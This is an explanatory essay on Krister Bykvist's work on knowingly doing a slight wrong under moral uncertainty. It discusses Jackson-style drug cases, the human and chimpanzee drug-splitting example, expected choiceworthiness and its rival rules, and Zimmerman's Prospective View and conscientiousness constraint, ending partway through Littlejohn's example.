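# Krister Bykvist on doing wrong knowingly under moral uncertainty

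## Bykvist's 2011 paper and the medical case behind it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about ordinary facts. A person with £20 may know that it would buy either a meal out or four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years, but not know whether she has a duty to buy the nets. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use this example in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to introduce the question of how someone ought to act while such doubts remain.

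A person who is unsure which moral theory is true can have good reason to choose an act that is wrong according to every theory she takes seriously. The philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed such choices in "How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with It" (2011). They arise when each act that might be right might also be gravely wrong, while another act is certain to be wrong, but only slightly. Choosing the slightly wrong act seems sensible, but it also seems to be deliberate wrongdoing. The puzzle is whether a conscientious person's choice can be both.

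The paper is on pages 31 to 47 of *Neither/Nor*, a collection that Rysiek Sliwinski and Frans Svensson edited for the philosopher Erik Carlson's fiftieth birthday. The book is volume 58 of Uppsala Philosophical Studies. According to Uppsala University's list of publication series (*Skriftserier*), these volumes consist mainly of research communications from the philosophy department and are not sold in bookshops, though the department supplies single copies. Bykvist was at Oxford when the paper appeared, and says he taught there from 2001 to 2013. He is now professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University.

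### Jackson's drug case

Frank Jackson published the medical case behind the paper's topic in the journal *Ethics* in 1991. In MacAskill and colleagues' version, a patient called Greg has either condition A or condition C. His doctor, Susan, thinks the two are equally likely and cannot get further evidence. She can give him one of three drugs.

| | Greg has condition A (50%) | Greg has condition C (50%) |
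|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure | Death |
| Drug B | Almost complete cure | Almost complete cure |
| Drug C | Death | Complete cure |

Susan can be certain before she treats Greg that drug B is not the best choice, because drug A would do more for him if he has condition A, and drug C would if he has condition C. But drugs A and C each carry a 50 per cent risk of killing him, and the most she could gain by taking that risk is a complete cure instead of an almost complete one. MacAskill and colleagues add that Greg in fact has condition C. In one sense, then, Susan ought to give him drug C, since it would cure him, but they think doing so would be reckless given what she knows.

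The case counts against the plausible rule that one should do whatever is most likely to be best. Drugs A and C each have a 0.5 chance of being best and drug B has no chance, so the rule ranks drug B last. But the rule ignores how much worse than the best an option might turn out to be. Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, takes this into account. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete cure is worth 100, an almost complete cure 95 and death 0. Drugs A and C then have an expected value of 50 each (half of 100 plus half of 0), and drug B has 95. The exact figures don't matter much, because at even odds drug B has the highest expected value as long as an almost complete cure is worth more than 50. If it is worth 95, Susan would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of the diagnosis for the matching drug to have a higher expected value than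 drug B.

Susan's choice resembles ordinary caution. In *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, an essay for a general audience, Bykvist describes Julia, who is deciding whether to speed around a blind corner. There is a 0.2 chance that someone is crossing. Speeding is worth −20 if someone is and 15 if not, while going slowly is worth 10 either way. The expected values are 8 for speeding and 10 for going slowly, so Julia should slow down, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that speeding would have turned out better. Susan's choice sounds stranger because some other drug is certain to be better than drug B, but the reasoning is the same.

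Donald Regan gave a similar example before Jackson, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Philosophers still tend to call a case a "Jackson case" when the sensible option is known not to be the best one and each option that might be best might also be disastrous.

### From medical doubt to moral doubt

Now suppose the doctor knows all the medical facts but is unsure which moral theory is true. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, she can divide a drug between a human patient and a chimpanzee, and she does not know how much the chimpanzee's welfare matters. The columns of the table now stand for moral theories instead of medical conditions, and the entries show how each option fares on each theory.

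A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues count an option as wrong, on a theory, if some available alternative is more choiceworthy on that theory, so even a slight shortfall is a slight wrong. They set this definition aside only when they discuss supererogation, meaning acts that go beyond duty. This demanding standard is part of the reason "doing wrong knowingly" can describe something as mild as splitting a drug. If a theory required only acts that are good enough, the safe option might not be wrong at all, in which case there would be no puzzle.

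MacAskill and colleagues use a separate word, "appropriate", for what to do under moral doubt. An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person, with the same options and the same beliefs, would prefer no alternative to it. An option can therefore be appropriate even if it is wrong on every theory in which someone has any credence. They do object to choosing such an option when there is an alternative that all of those theories permit, but a Jackson case contains no such alternative.

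The moral counterpart of expected value is expected choiceworthiness: an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by credence in that theory and summed. With two theories, T₁ and T₂, the expected choiceworthiness of an option X is

credence in T₁ × choiceworthiness of X on T₁ + credence in T₂ × choiceworthiness of X on T₂.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising this sum when the credences are well defined and it makes sense to compare amounts of choiceworthiness across the theories. The result is often hedging, which means choosing an option because it does tolerably well on several moral theories, even if it is best on none. (In *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* Bykvist uses the word more narrowly, for choosing an option that is sure to be permissible.)

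It is harder to deny that the safe option is wrong when the doctor's doubt is moral rather than factual. In the drug case, a moral theory can take her ignorance of the facts into account. A utilitarian may hold, for example, that the right act is the one with the highest expected well-being, which makes drug B the right drug to give. Once the doctor knows the facts, this reply no longer helps, because the two theories rank different options first and neither ranks the safe option first. Anyone who still wants to call the safe option right has to let obligation depend on the doctor's evidence about morality as well as her evidence about medicine.

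The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts this. On his Prospective View, what one ought to do depends on one's evidence, including evidence about value. He rejects the Objective View, on which it depends on the facts, whatever one's evidence. The review of his book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference with a variant of Jackson's case. Jill, a physician, is treating a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for the patient, Jill believes that drug B would be, and the evidence available to her favours drug C. She ought to give drug A on the Objective View and drug C on the Prospective View, and on both views what she ought to do doesn't depend on which drug she believes is best.

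Susan's sensible choice is to give Greg drug B. On the Prospective View she ought to do this and so does nothing wrong, but on the Objective View she knowingly does wrong. The two views disagree in the same way when the uncertainty is moral. Claire Field reports widespread agreement that someone with an appropriate concern for moral value would take the safe option in a case of this kind. The dispute is over whether that makes the safe option right, as Zimmerman holds, or whether the best option remains right and something else explains why a conscientious person would avoid it.

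In Field's version of the case, each risky option has a moral value of either +100 or −100, and the safe option has a value of 0. If the two possibilities are equally likely, all three options have an expected value of 0, so expected value gives no reason to prefer the safe one. Someone who still thinks it reckless to gamble must be giving extra weight to the possible loss. Jackson's case doesn't require this extra weight, because drug B is almost as good as the best drug. The argument for knowingly doing a slight wrong is therefore strongest when the option chosen is only slightly worse than the best one.

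### Bykvist's position in 2011 and afterwards

Bykvist seems to have sided with the Objective View, on which an agent's obligations do not depend on what the agent could have known. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) cites a 2011 work by Bykvist for this view, alongside works by G. E. Moore, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Peter Graham, and uses an example from Thomson. Billy comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the switch in his hallway. Through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this causes a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour Alice. According to the Objective View, Billy had an obligation not to flip the switch.

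Few people would blame Billy for it, and Kiesewetter points out that if he did violate an obligation, then it is possible to violate one rationally and blamelessly. But Billy has an obvious defence, since he did not know he was doing anything wrong. The doctor who hedges between moral theories lacks this defence, because she knows that her act is wrong, though not which act would have been right. So even if the Objective View is compatible with Billy's innocence, it still has to explain hers.

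The 2011 paper itself contains part of an explanation. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, restates Regan's case so that the outcomes are degrees of wrongness. There are two equally likely states of the world. One option is a very minor wrong in both. Each of the other two is right in one state and a major wrong in the other. Gustafsson suggests that a morally conscientious person would choose the minor wrong. If that option were instead almost as wrong as the major wrongs, she would take her chances with one of the others. So conscientious people seem to care about avoiding wrong acts in proportion to how wrong they are. For this idea, he cites page 37 of Bykvist's paper and a 2010 article by Graham.

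Made-up numbers can illustrate what the idea requires. Suppose a major wrong counts as 100 units of wrongness and a right act as 0, so that each gamble has an expected wrongness of 50. A sure wrong is then clearly preferable to a gamble if it counts as 1 unit, but not if it counts as 90. In both situations, the right act is better than the sure wrong, which is better than the major wrong, so a person who knew only this order could not tell which situation she was in. Gustafsson concludes that if conscientious people minimise expected wrongness, which he considers a natural way of spelling out the idea, then wrongness must come in measurable amounts.

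This is a substantial commitment, and a stronger one when the rival theories are moral, because the amounts must then be comparable across theories. MacAskill and colleagues regard the failure of such comparisons as one of the most serious problems for any account like theirs. In a Jackson case, however, the doctor only needs to recognise that a slight wrong on either theory is much less serious than a grave wrong on the other, which requires less than a full scale.

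Zimmerman described a moral Jackson case in his 2008 book, before Bykvist did. Bykvist returned to the subject several times after 2011. In *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism*, a chapter that the 2020 book dates to 2014, Bykvist (2013) asks what to do if you think human and animal lives are both valuable but are unsure how they compare, or if you take the risk of human extinction seriously but are unsure how bad extinction would be. According to the abstract, some philosophers think consequentialists can handle such doubts only by radically revising their theory to take account of the agent's evidence for different hypotheses about value. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bykvist (2017) surveys the wider field for the journal *Philosophy Compass*. In *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Bykvist (2018) criticizes Zimmerman directly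 and argues that a morally conscientious agent can rationally choose an option that is sure to be wrong.

Bykvist's book with MacAskill and Ord followed in 2020. In the acknowledgements, they say that section III of the first chapter draws "to some extent" on two of Bykvist's papers, the one from 2011 and the chapter on environmental ethics. They reply there to five objections to taking moral uncertainty seriously, two of which concern conscientiousness and blame, but they do not say which reply comes from which paper. They also cite the 2011 paper in two notes to section II, once where they introduce the moral version of Jackson's case and once for the judgement that it would be morally reckless of Susan not to choose the safe option. Section II is also partly based on MacAskill's doctoral thesis. The notes therefore connect Bykvist's paper with the structure of the moral case and the verdict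 on it, while Susan, her patients and the numbers come from the later book.

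## Dividing a drug between a human and a chimpanzee

In the moral version of Jackson's case, Susan has two patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Both have the same condition and are about to die, and Susan has one vial of a drug that can help. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that if Anne gets all of it, she will survive with a disability, at half the welfare she would have if healthy. If Charlotte gets all of it, she will recover completely. If Susan splits the drug, both will survive with slightly less than half the welfare of a healthy life.

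Susan knows these facts, and she is certain that the patients' welfare should be added together. But she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value (the humans-only view) and that it has the same value as human welfare (the equal-weight view). She has to act before she can learn more.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Score on the humans-only view | Score on the equal-weight view |
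|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is 1 point worse than the best option on the humans-only view and 2 points worse on the equal-weight view. Giving the whole drug to one patient is right on one view but 50 points worse than the best option on the other, so the choice has the same structure as the one in Jackson's case.

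### When splitting has the highest expected score

At even credences, giving everything to Anne has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, since that option is worth 50 on either view. Giving everything to Charlotte also comes to 50 (half of 0 plus half of 100). Splitting the drug comes to 73.5 (half of 49 plus half of 98), far more than either alternative, although it is best on neither view.

MacAskill and colleagues don't calculate how far Susan's credences could shift before splitting stopped winning, but their figures determine it. Let p be her credence in the equal-weight view. The expected scores are then:

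- all to Anne: 50
- split: 49(1 − p) + 98p = 49 + 49p
- all to Charlotte: 100p

Splitting the drug beats giving it all to Anne if 49 + 49p > 50, which means p is above 1/49, or about 2 per cent. It beats giving it all to Charlotte if 49 + 49p > 100p, which means p is below 49/51, or about 96 per cent. Even if Susan were 95 per cent sure that the right act was to give Charlotte the whole drug, splitting it would still have the highest expected score.

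The range is this wide because half the drug does nearly as much for Anne as all of it. If half the drug did exactly half as much good, Anne would have 25 and Charlotte 50, so splitting would score 25 on the humans-only view and 75 on the equal-weight view. All three options would then tie if Susan gave the two views equal credence, and at any other credence, giving the whole drug to either Anne or Charlotte would beat splitting it. Moral doubt therefore gives Susan a reason to divide the drug only if doing so sacrifices little of the good it could do.

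Susan's certainty that splitting is wrong also depends on her considering only two views. If chimpanzee welfare had half the weight of human welfare, splitting would score 73.5 and each alternative 50, so splitting would be right. If p in the formulas above stands for the weight of chimpanzee welfare, splitting is the best option at any weight between 1/49 and 49/51. If Susan had even a little credence in a weight within that range, she could no longer be certain that splitting was wrong. Many people who wonder how much animals matter probably do have some credence in such views. Susan does wrong knowingly by splitting only if her doubts are all-or-nothing, for example about whether chimpanzees have any moral standing.

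### Two rules on which Susan should never split

Expected choiceworthiness has two simpler rivals. Under My Favourite Theory, which Edward Gracely proposed in 1996, one should follow the moral theory one finds most likely. Under My Favourite Option, one should choose the option most likely to be right.

If Susan finds the two views equally likely, both rules allow her to give the whole drug to either Anne or Charlotte, but forbid her to split it. They forbid splitting whatever her credences, because it is wrong on both views and so has no chance of being right. If she had 51 per cent credence in the equal-weight view, both rules would require her to give Charlotte everything, despite a 49 per cent risk that this is extremely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that a rule is mistaken if it requires the appropriate option to be best on some theory.

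A defender of either rule could reject the intuition about Susan. But My Favourite Theory has a further problem, because its recommendation depends on how one counts theories. In another of the book's examples, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is more equally distributed. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for worse-off people. She is unsure how much more weight, so she divides the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism. Every version favours the more equal distribution, but My Favourite Theory recommends the larger total, because utilitarianism is the single theory in which she has most credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a refined form of the rule, would merge two theories only if Tracy were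 certain never to face a choice on which they disagreed. The 98 versions disagree in some rare cases, so they would still count as separate theories.

My Favourite Option gets Tracy's case right, since the equal distribution has a 98 per cent chance of being right. But it ignores the stakes in Susan's case, just as the similar rule did in Jackson's drug case.

Jacob Ross has described the problem as one of deciding which theory to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming to choose whatever would be best if it were true. Susan's case also counts against this description, because she shouldn't aim at that for either of her theories. She could accept a view that gives chimpanzee welfare half weight, which would lead her to split the drug, but MacAskill and colleagues ask why anyone should accept a theory they know to be false.

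### Two senses of "ought"

In one sense, Susan ought not to split the drug, since splitting is impermissible on both views. MacAskill and colleagues argue that in another sense she ought to split it. If "ought" had only one sense, her conclusion that she ought to split the drug would contradict both views she has credence in, and she would have to give them up. But nobody thinks that deciding to split the drug should change her mind about chimpanzees.

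According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jackson's drug case casts doubt on even the weak principle that if you are certain you objectively ought to do something, you also ought to do it given your beliefs. Susan's case does the same, since she is certain that she objectively ought not to split the drug.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty generates any "ought" of its own. On their view, Susan simply ought to do what the true moral theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues put pressure on this position by giving her another option. Suppose she knows that she will reflect on morality at length in the future. For $5 she can receive a letter from her future self, setting out her later views about human and chimpanzee welfare and her reasons for them. It seems clear that she should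 buy the letter, revise her credences and then treat her patients. But on the humans-only view, buying the letter and giving Anne the drug is worse than giving Anne the drug and keeping the $5. The same goes for Charlotte on the equal-weight view. So whichever view is true, buying the letter isn't part of the best course of action, and someone who recognises only the objective "ought" can't explain why Susan should buy it. (To keep other benefits of moral knowledge out of the example, they assume that she will afterwards forget the whole episode.)

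A good compromise makes it much less urgent to find out the truth, as the scores in the table show. If the letter were certain to tell her which view was true, she would score 50 or 100 with equal probability, for an average of 75. Splitting the drug without the letter already gives her 73.5, so the letter is worth at most 1.5 points. If she couldn't split the drug, it would be worth at most 25.

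Zimmerman could accept all of this advice without accepting two senses of "ought", since his Prospective View already takes Susan's doubts about value into account. On that view, the claim that chimpanzee welfare has no value doesn't by itself imply that she ought to give Anne the whole drug. She can therefore conclude that she ought to split it, in the only sense of "ought" there is, without changing her credences. The argument about revising credences works only if her two views are about what she ought to do regardless of her evidence, and MacAskill and colleagues assume this when they label the options "permissible" and "extremely wrong". They make a good case that Susan needs guidance that takes her doubts into account, but a weaker one that this guidance must use a second sense of "ought".

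### How much the theories have to be comparable

Suppose Susan knew only how each view ranked the options, and not how wrong each option was. The humans-only view ranks Anne first, splitting second and Charlotte last, and the equal-weight view reverses that order. For theories that provide only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda Rule from voting theory. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the rule weights those points by one's credence in the theory.

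Splitting the drug gets 1 point on each view. Giving it all to Anne gets 2 points on the humans-only view and none on the equal-weight view, and giving it all to Charlotte gets the opposite. With equal credence in the two views, all three options average 1 point. Otherwise, the option that is best on the more likely view has the highest average. Some people would still prefer splitting at equal credences, but MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a kind of risk aversion, and they are neutral about risk by default.

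Adding another option can break the tie. Suppose Susan could also spill a few drops before splitting the drug, leaving each patient with 48 instead of 49. Nobody would choose this, but it ranks just below the ordinary split on both views, so the ordinary split gains a point on each. At even credences, the ordinary split would then have 2 points, against 1.5 for giving the whole drug to either patient. The book discusses this kind of sensitivity to the list of options as an objection to the rule.

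In the book review *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, Rosenqvist (2024) wonders whether decision rules need to accommodate theories that only rank options. Someone might believe that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context. This belief is too vague to act on, and the sensible response is to find out more or set it aside rather than invent a rule for it. Rosenqvist suggests that ranking-only theories might likewise be revised to fit expected choiceworthiness, which would also keep the account simpler. But a Kantian may think that murder is worse than lying and that there is no fact about how much worse. That view is already complete, and giving it numbers would replace it with a different one.

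Even if both theories provide degrees of wrongness, it may be impossible to compare those degrees across theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two reasons for this. The Reference Problem is that theories may rate options by different things, such as welfare and rights. This doesn't affect Susan, since both of her views are about welfare. The Scale Problem does affect her. If we multiplied every score on the equal-weight view by ten, it would still be the same view, with the same ranking and the same relative gaps between options. But it would have ten times the influence on the expected scores, and Makins argues that nothing within the theories determines which scale to use.

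Susan's two views agree about the value of Anne's welfare, which could fix the scale between them. It is natural to give Anne's 50 points the same weight on both. This fits Tarsney's (2018) argument in *Intertheoretic value comparison* that theories with enough shared principles often allow precise comparisons, even if very different theories do not.

The comparison doesn't have to be precise, either. Suppose a point on the equal-weight view is worth k points on the humans-only view. If Susan gives the two views equal credence, the expected shortfall from the best option is (1 + 2k)/2 for splitting, 25k for giving everything to Anne and 25 for giving everything to Charlotte. Splitting has the smallest shortfall when k is between 1/48 and 24.5. Susan could therefore misjudge the relative scale by a factor of twenty in either direction and still be right to split.

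Some proposals put theories on a common scale even when no real comparison between them is possible. Ted Lockhart proposes treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally important on every theory. For Susan this gap is already 50 points on both views, so nothing changes. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are. The variances across Susan's three options are almost the same (about 545 and 534), so splitting the drug is again the best option. These proposals still need degrees of wrongness within each theory, but they set the exchange rate between theories by a principle of equal influence instead of discovering it.

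### Less than best, but not wrong

If both of Susan's views allowed shortfalls of a point or two, she would not knowingly do wrong by splitting the drug. Even according to My Favourite Option, she should then split it, because splitting would be the only option certain to be right.

To remove the puzzle in general, though, the theories would have to permit much larger shortfalls. Suppose splitting left each patient with s points of welfare instead of 49. With equal credence in the two views, its expected score would be 1.5s, which is more than 50 when s is above 33⅓. Just above that threshold, splitting would be nearly a third worse than the best option on both views but still have the highest expected score. A theory that permitted this would give doctors a lot of leeway in matters of life and death.

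The usual reason for permitting less than the best doesn't apply to Susan. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its way and lose them. Common-sense morality permits you either to make the sacrifice or to refuse. They explain this by distinguishing how strongly a reason requires an act from how strongly it justifies one. An option is permissible if the justification for it is at least as strong as the requirement to do anything else. In their illustration, saving the five has a requiring strength of 5, while your right over your own body gives refusing a justifying strength of 10. Susan isn't being asked to give up anything of her own, so on the equal-weight view she would need some other justification for giving Charlotte less than the full dose.

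Kaczmarek and Lloyd also object that maximising expected choiceworthiness almost always makes only one option appropriate, even for someone confident in a theory that leaves her free to choose. They propose comparing expected requiring and justifying strengths instead. MacAskill and colleagues would still count the better-supported of two permitted options as more choiceworthy, but they allow that we might need a separate theory of what is permissible under uncertainty.

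### Whether moral doubt is like doubt about the facts

MacAskill and colleagues defend expected choiceworthiness mainly by analogy with expected value. They argue that we don't use a separate decision theory for doubts about biology, so it would be arbitrary to use one for doubts about morality. People also may not know whether their doubt is moral or empirical. In one example, Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell if this is because she doesn't know what chickens experience or because she doesn't know what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might have to do a lot of work to find out which she had before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

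Rosenqvist offers a similar comparison. His neighbours wanted to kill some friendly rats, and he supposes they were 99.9 per cent certain that rats have no moral standing. The same people would have refused to put down poison that had a small risk of killing a child. Yet taking a 0.1 per cent risk of killing a creature with moral standing seems just as problematic as killing a creature that has a 0.1 per cent chance of having moral standing.

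Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, lists three serious worries about the analogy: the comparison of values across theories, the use of intermediate probabilities for moral claims, and the possibility of uncertainty at higher levels. Intermediate probabilities may seem out of place because basic moral claims, if true, are necessarily true. MacAskill and colleagues reply that mathematical truths are also necessary, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. They concede that this departs from standard probability theory, in which every necessary truth has probability 1.

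If Susan also doubts that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, she faces higher-level uncertainty. She seems to need a rule for handling that doubt, and perhaps another for doubts about that rule. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who could have doubts at any given level needn't have them at every level at once. Susan can follow the guidance at the first level where she has no doubts. They have no answer for someone who has doubts at every level, but they point out that anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same difficulty.

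Charitable giving seems to fit the analogy less well. If each further pound does as much good as the last, a donor who maximises expected value will normally give everything to one charity. But Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it intuitively attractive to divide donations in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend each charity, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A supporter of expected choiceworthiness could say this intuition is mistaken. Susan's choice doesn't show which view is right, because the drug's unusual effects give her a reason to split it on either approach.

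Makins accepts the analogy but thinks that expected choiceworthiness is a poor way of applying it. Besides the problem of comparing theories, he raises two objections. Some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, provide no scores or even rankings, so a person with any credence in them can't calculate an expected score. And a theory with high enough stakes can outweigh all the others, however unlikely it is. Susan, for example, might have 1 per cent credence in a view on which dividing a patient's medicine is a terrible betrayal, worth −10,000, while the other options are worth 0. If she divided the remaining credence equally between her original views, the expected score of splitting would fall from 73.5 to about −27, while each undivided option would score 49.5. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, she would then have to take the gamble that seemed reckless, even though she is almost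 certain that the added view is false.

Makins's remedy is to replace a theory's score for an option with how strongly the agent desires that option, supposing the theory is true. Susan would ask how much she would want to split the drug if chimpanzee welfare counted equally, taking into account everything she cares about. She could do this even for theories that don't assign numbers to options, and all her answers would be on the single scale of her own desires. Her desires also wouldn't have to grow in proportion to a theory's stakes, so an improbable theory needn't outweigh the others. Richard Bradley doubts that we can compare desires across different suppositions. Makins replies that we easily compare beliefs across suppositions, as when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

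This makes the rational choice depend on how much Susan cares about morality. A doctor who was indifferent to chimpanzees, even supposing they mattered as much as humans, could rationally give Anne the whole drug. Makins accepts this because he is concerned only with choosing the best means to one's ends, and such a doctor could still be criticized morally. But MacAskill and colleagues ask about a doctor who cares more about avoiding more serious wrongs. Her desires would follow the stakes fairly closely, so she would still split the drug in the original case, but she would have less protection from being swamped.

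## Whether a conscientious doctor can do what she knows is wrong

A doctor who cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than slight ones will split the drug, and Zimmerman and Bykvist both think she should. They disagree about whether she does wrong by splitting it. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman argues from the premise that a person acting conscientiously never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong. She sometimes has to act without any belief about whether her act is right or wrong, so the premise doesn't limit her to acts she believes to be right.

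### Zimmerman's argument against the Objective View

Zimmerman applies the constraint to a version of Jackson's drug case in which Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. As with Greg, one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and each is equally likely to be the cure. Drug B is certain to cure him partially. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, gives Zimmerman's values as 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for no treatment and −100 for death. Drugs A and C therefore each have an expected value of −25, while drug B has an expected value of 40. In fact, drug A would cure John completely.

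The argument has four steps.

1. A person acting conscientiously never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong.
2. If Jill acts conscientiously, she gives John drug B.
3. Jill knows that drug B is not the best option. If she accepts the Objective View, she therefore believes that giving it is wrong.
4. So if Jill accepts the Objective View and acts conscientiously, she deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Step 1 rules this out, so the Objective View is false.

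To reach this conclusion, Zimmerman also has to assume that a person could accept the true theory of obligation and still act conscientiously. Even if the Objective View were true, Jill might never have heard of it, and could then give drug B without believing it wrong. Spelman (2017), in *Review of "Ignorance and Moral Obligation", by Michael J. Zimmerman*, writes that, according to the objection, people who accept the Objective View must sometimes violate it to act conscientiously.

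Jill can't plead ignorance, as Billy could when he flipped the switch in his hallway. Littlejohn points out in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* that she isn't trying to do what is best when she gives drug B. She isn't minimising her risk of doing wrong either, since on the Objective View giving drug B is certain to be wrong.

Zimmerman also has an argument that doesn't rely on the constraint. *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (Zimmerman 2007) describes a doctor who is driving to a patient and reaches a fork with three routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of the other two takes 25 minutes and the other two hours, but she doesn't know which is which. At even odds, a guess would take 72.5 minutes on average, so she ought to take route A. Suppose she tosses a coin instead and happens to arrive in 25 minutes. Zimmerman thinks the patient could still justifiably complain that she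 had wronged him by gambling with his health. A supporter of the Objective View can reply that she may be to blame even if she has done nothing wrong, as G. E. Moore said of drivers who fail to slow down at a crossroads.

Recognising more than one sense of "ought", as MacAskill and colleagues do, would avoid the dispute. Zimmerman objects that this doesn't answer a conscientious person's question. If Jill asks a friend what she ought to do and the friend names a different drug for each sense, Jill still has to ask which drug to give. She can reasonably want a single answer, but someone who recognises several senses can give her one by saying which sense should guide her choice.

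### Extending the argument to doubts about value

To cover moral doubts like Susan's, Zimmerman uses what he calls expectable value, which allows for uncertainty about how valuable an outcome is as well as whether it will occur. To calculate it, he averages the possible values of each outcome, weighting each value by how strongly the agent's evidence supports it. He then multiplies each average by the probability of the outcome and adds up the results.

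Each of Susan's options has only one possible outcome. So if her evidence supports her two views equally, expectable value, like expected choiceworthiness, implies that she ought to split the drug and does nothing wrong by doing so.

Without this extension, Susan would know that splitting was wrong, and Zimmerman's own constraint would refute his view.

Littlejohn doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty should count equally. He imagines a father choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects her against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. The father considers this a disadvantage because it makes premarital sex safer. (Littlejohn notes that the real vaccines don't differ in this way.) It seems clear that the father fails his daughter if he chooses the lesser vaccine, however distorted his view of value is. Zimmerman can reply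 that evidence about value differs from mere opinion, but he then needs an account of such evidence that excludes the father's opinions.

### Bykvist's answer and the amended constraint

In his 2018 comments on Zimmerman, Bykvist argues that we have to give up the constraint to get the right verdict on choices like Susan's, where the uncertainty is fundamentally moral.

MacAskill and colleagues propose replacing the constraint with an amended version, on which a person acting conscientiously never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong *rather than something she believes to be right*. They call this amended version "Constraint 2". The one they reject is their "Constraint 1", which Zimmerman calls "Constraint #2".

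They think people accept Zimmerman's constraint because they confuse it with the amended one. Someone who believes that one act is wrong usually believes that some alternative is right, and then both constraints forbid the wrong act. Susan is an exception because she believes that splitting the drug is wrong but has no belief about which of the other two options is right.

A small change to her case supports this explanation. If Susan had a second vial, she could give each patient a full dose, which would be right on both of her views. Splitting one vial and leaving the other unused would then be indefensible, although it would be no worse for the patients than before. The amended constraint forbids splitting here but permits it in the original case.

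This shows that a supporter of the Objective View can reject Zimmerman's constraint without thinking that conscientious people are casual about wrongdoing. It doesn't show that the constraint is false. Spelman points out that Zimmerman relies on the constraint's plausibility without arguing for it. His opponents can therefore treat their reasons for the Objective View as reasons against the constraint, and the two sides reach an impasse. Spelman suggests that Zimmerman would do better to start from the claim that people deserve punishment only if they have violated an obligation. Spelman finds this claim more plausible than the constraint, and with some further assumptions it also counts against the Objective View.

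One way to resolve the impasse is to suppose that conscientious people care more about serious wrongs than minor ones. They would then knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid a large enough risk of a serious one.

Brian Weatherson objects that a person who cares about rightness as such is a moral fetishist, and that a good person cares about things like helping the needy and keeping promises. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. Someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient, but so would someone who didn't care whether her acts were wrong, because discovering that an act is wrong should lead her to change her other concerns. They add that even a fetishist can choose more or less rationally when she is unsure what is right.

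### The constraint turned against the Prospective View

Smith argues that Zimmerman's constraint also refutes his own view. In her example, Harry is treating Renee for a moderately serious tremor. He can prescribe treatment F, prescribe treatment G, or do nothing. He knows the possible outcomes but cannot estimate their probabilities.

| | What Renee might lose | Worst possible total value |
|---|---|---|
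| No treatment | Use of her right foot | −30 |
| Treatment F | Use of her left hand | −110 |
| Treatment G | Use of her right hand | −160 |

A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that doing nothing would not maximise expectable value, but not which treatment would. On the Prospective View, Harry now knows that doing nothing is wrong. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway, because he wouldn't risk the loss of a hand. If so, the constraint rules out the Prospective View just as it rules out the Objective View.

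The same reasoning would seem to support a rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Smith calls this a wild conclusion, since someone could devise a case in which even that rule was too hard to apply. She concludes that Zimmerman's form of argument is defective and can't establish any theory of obligation.

Littlejohn has a similar example in which the doctor has all the evidence she needs but doesn't trust her own arithmetic. Drug B would help her patient (a value of 40). One of two other drugs would cure him (80), and the other would kill him (−200). A professor will tell her which one cures if she solves a probability problem correctly. If she gets it wrong, he will mentally toss a coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. She answers 75 per cent, and he says that drug A cures.

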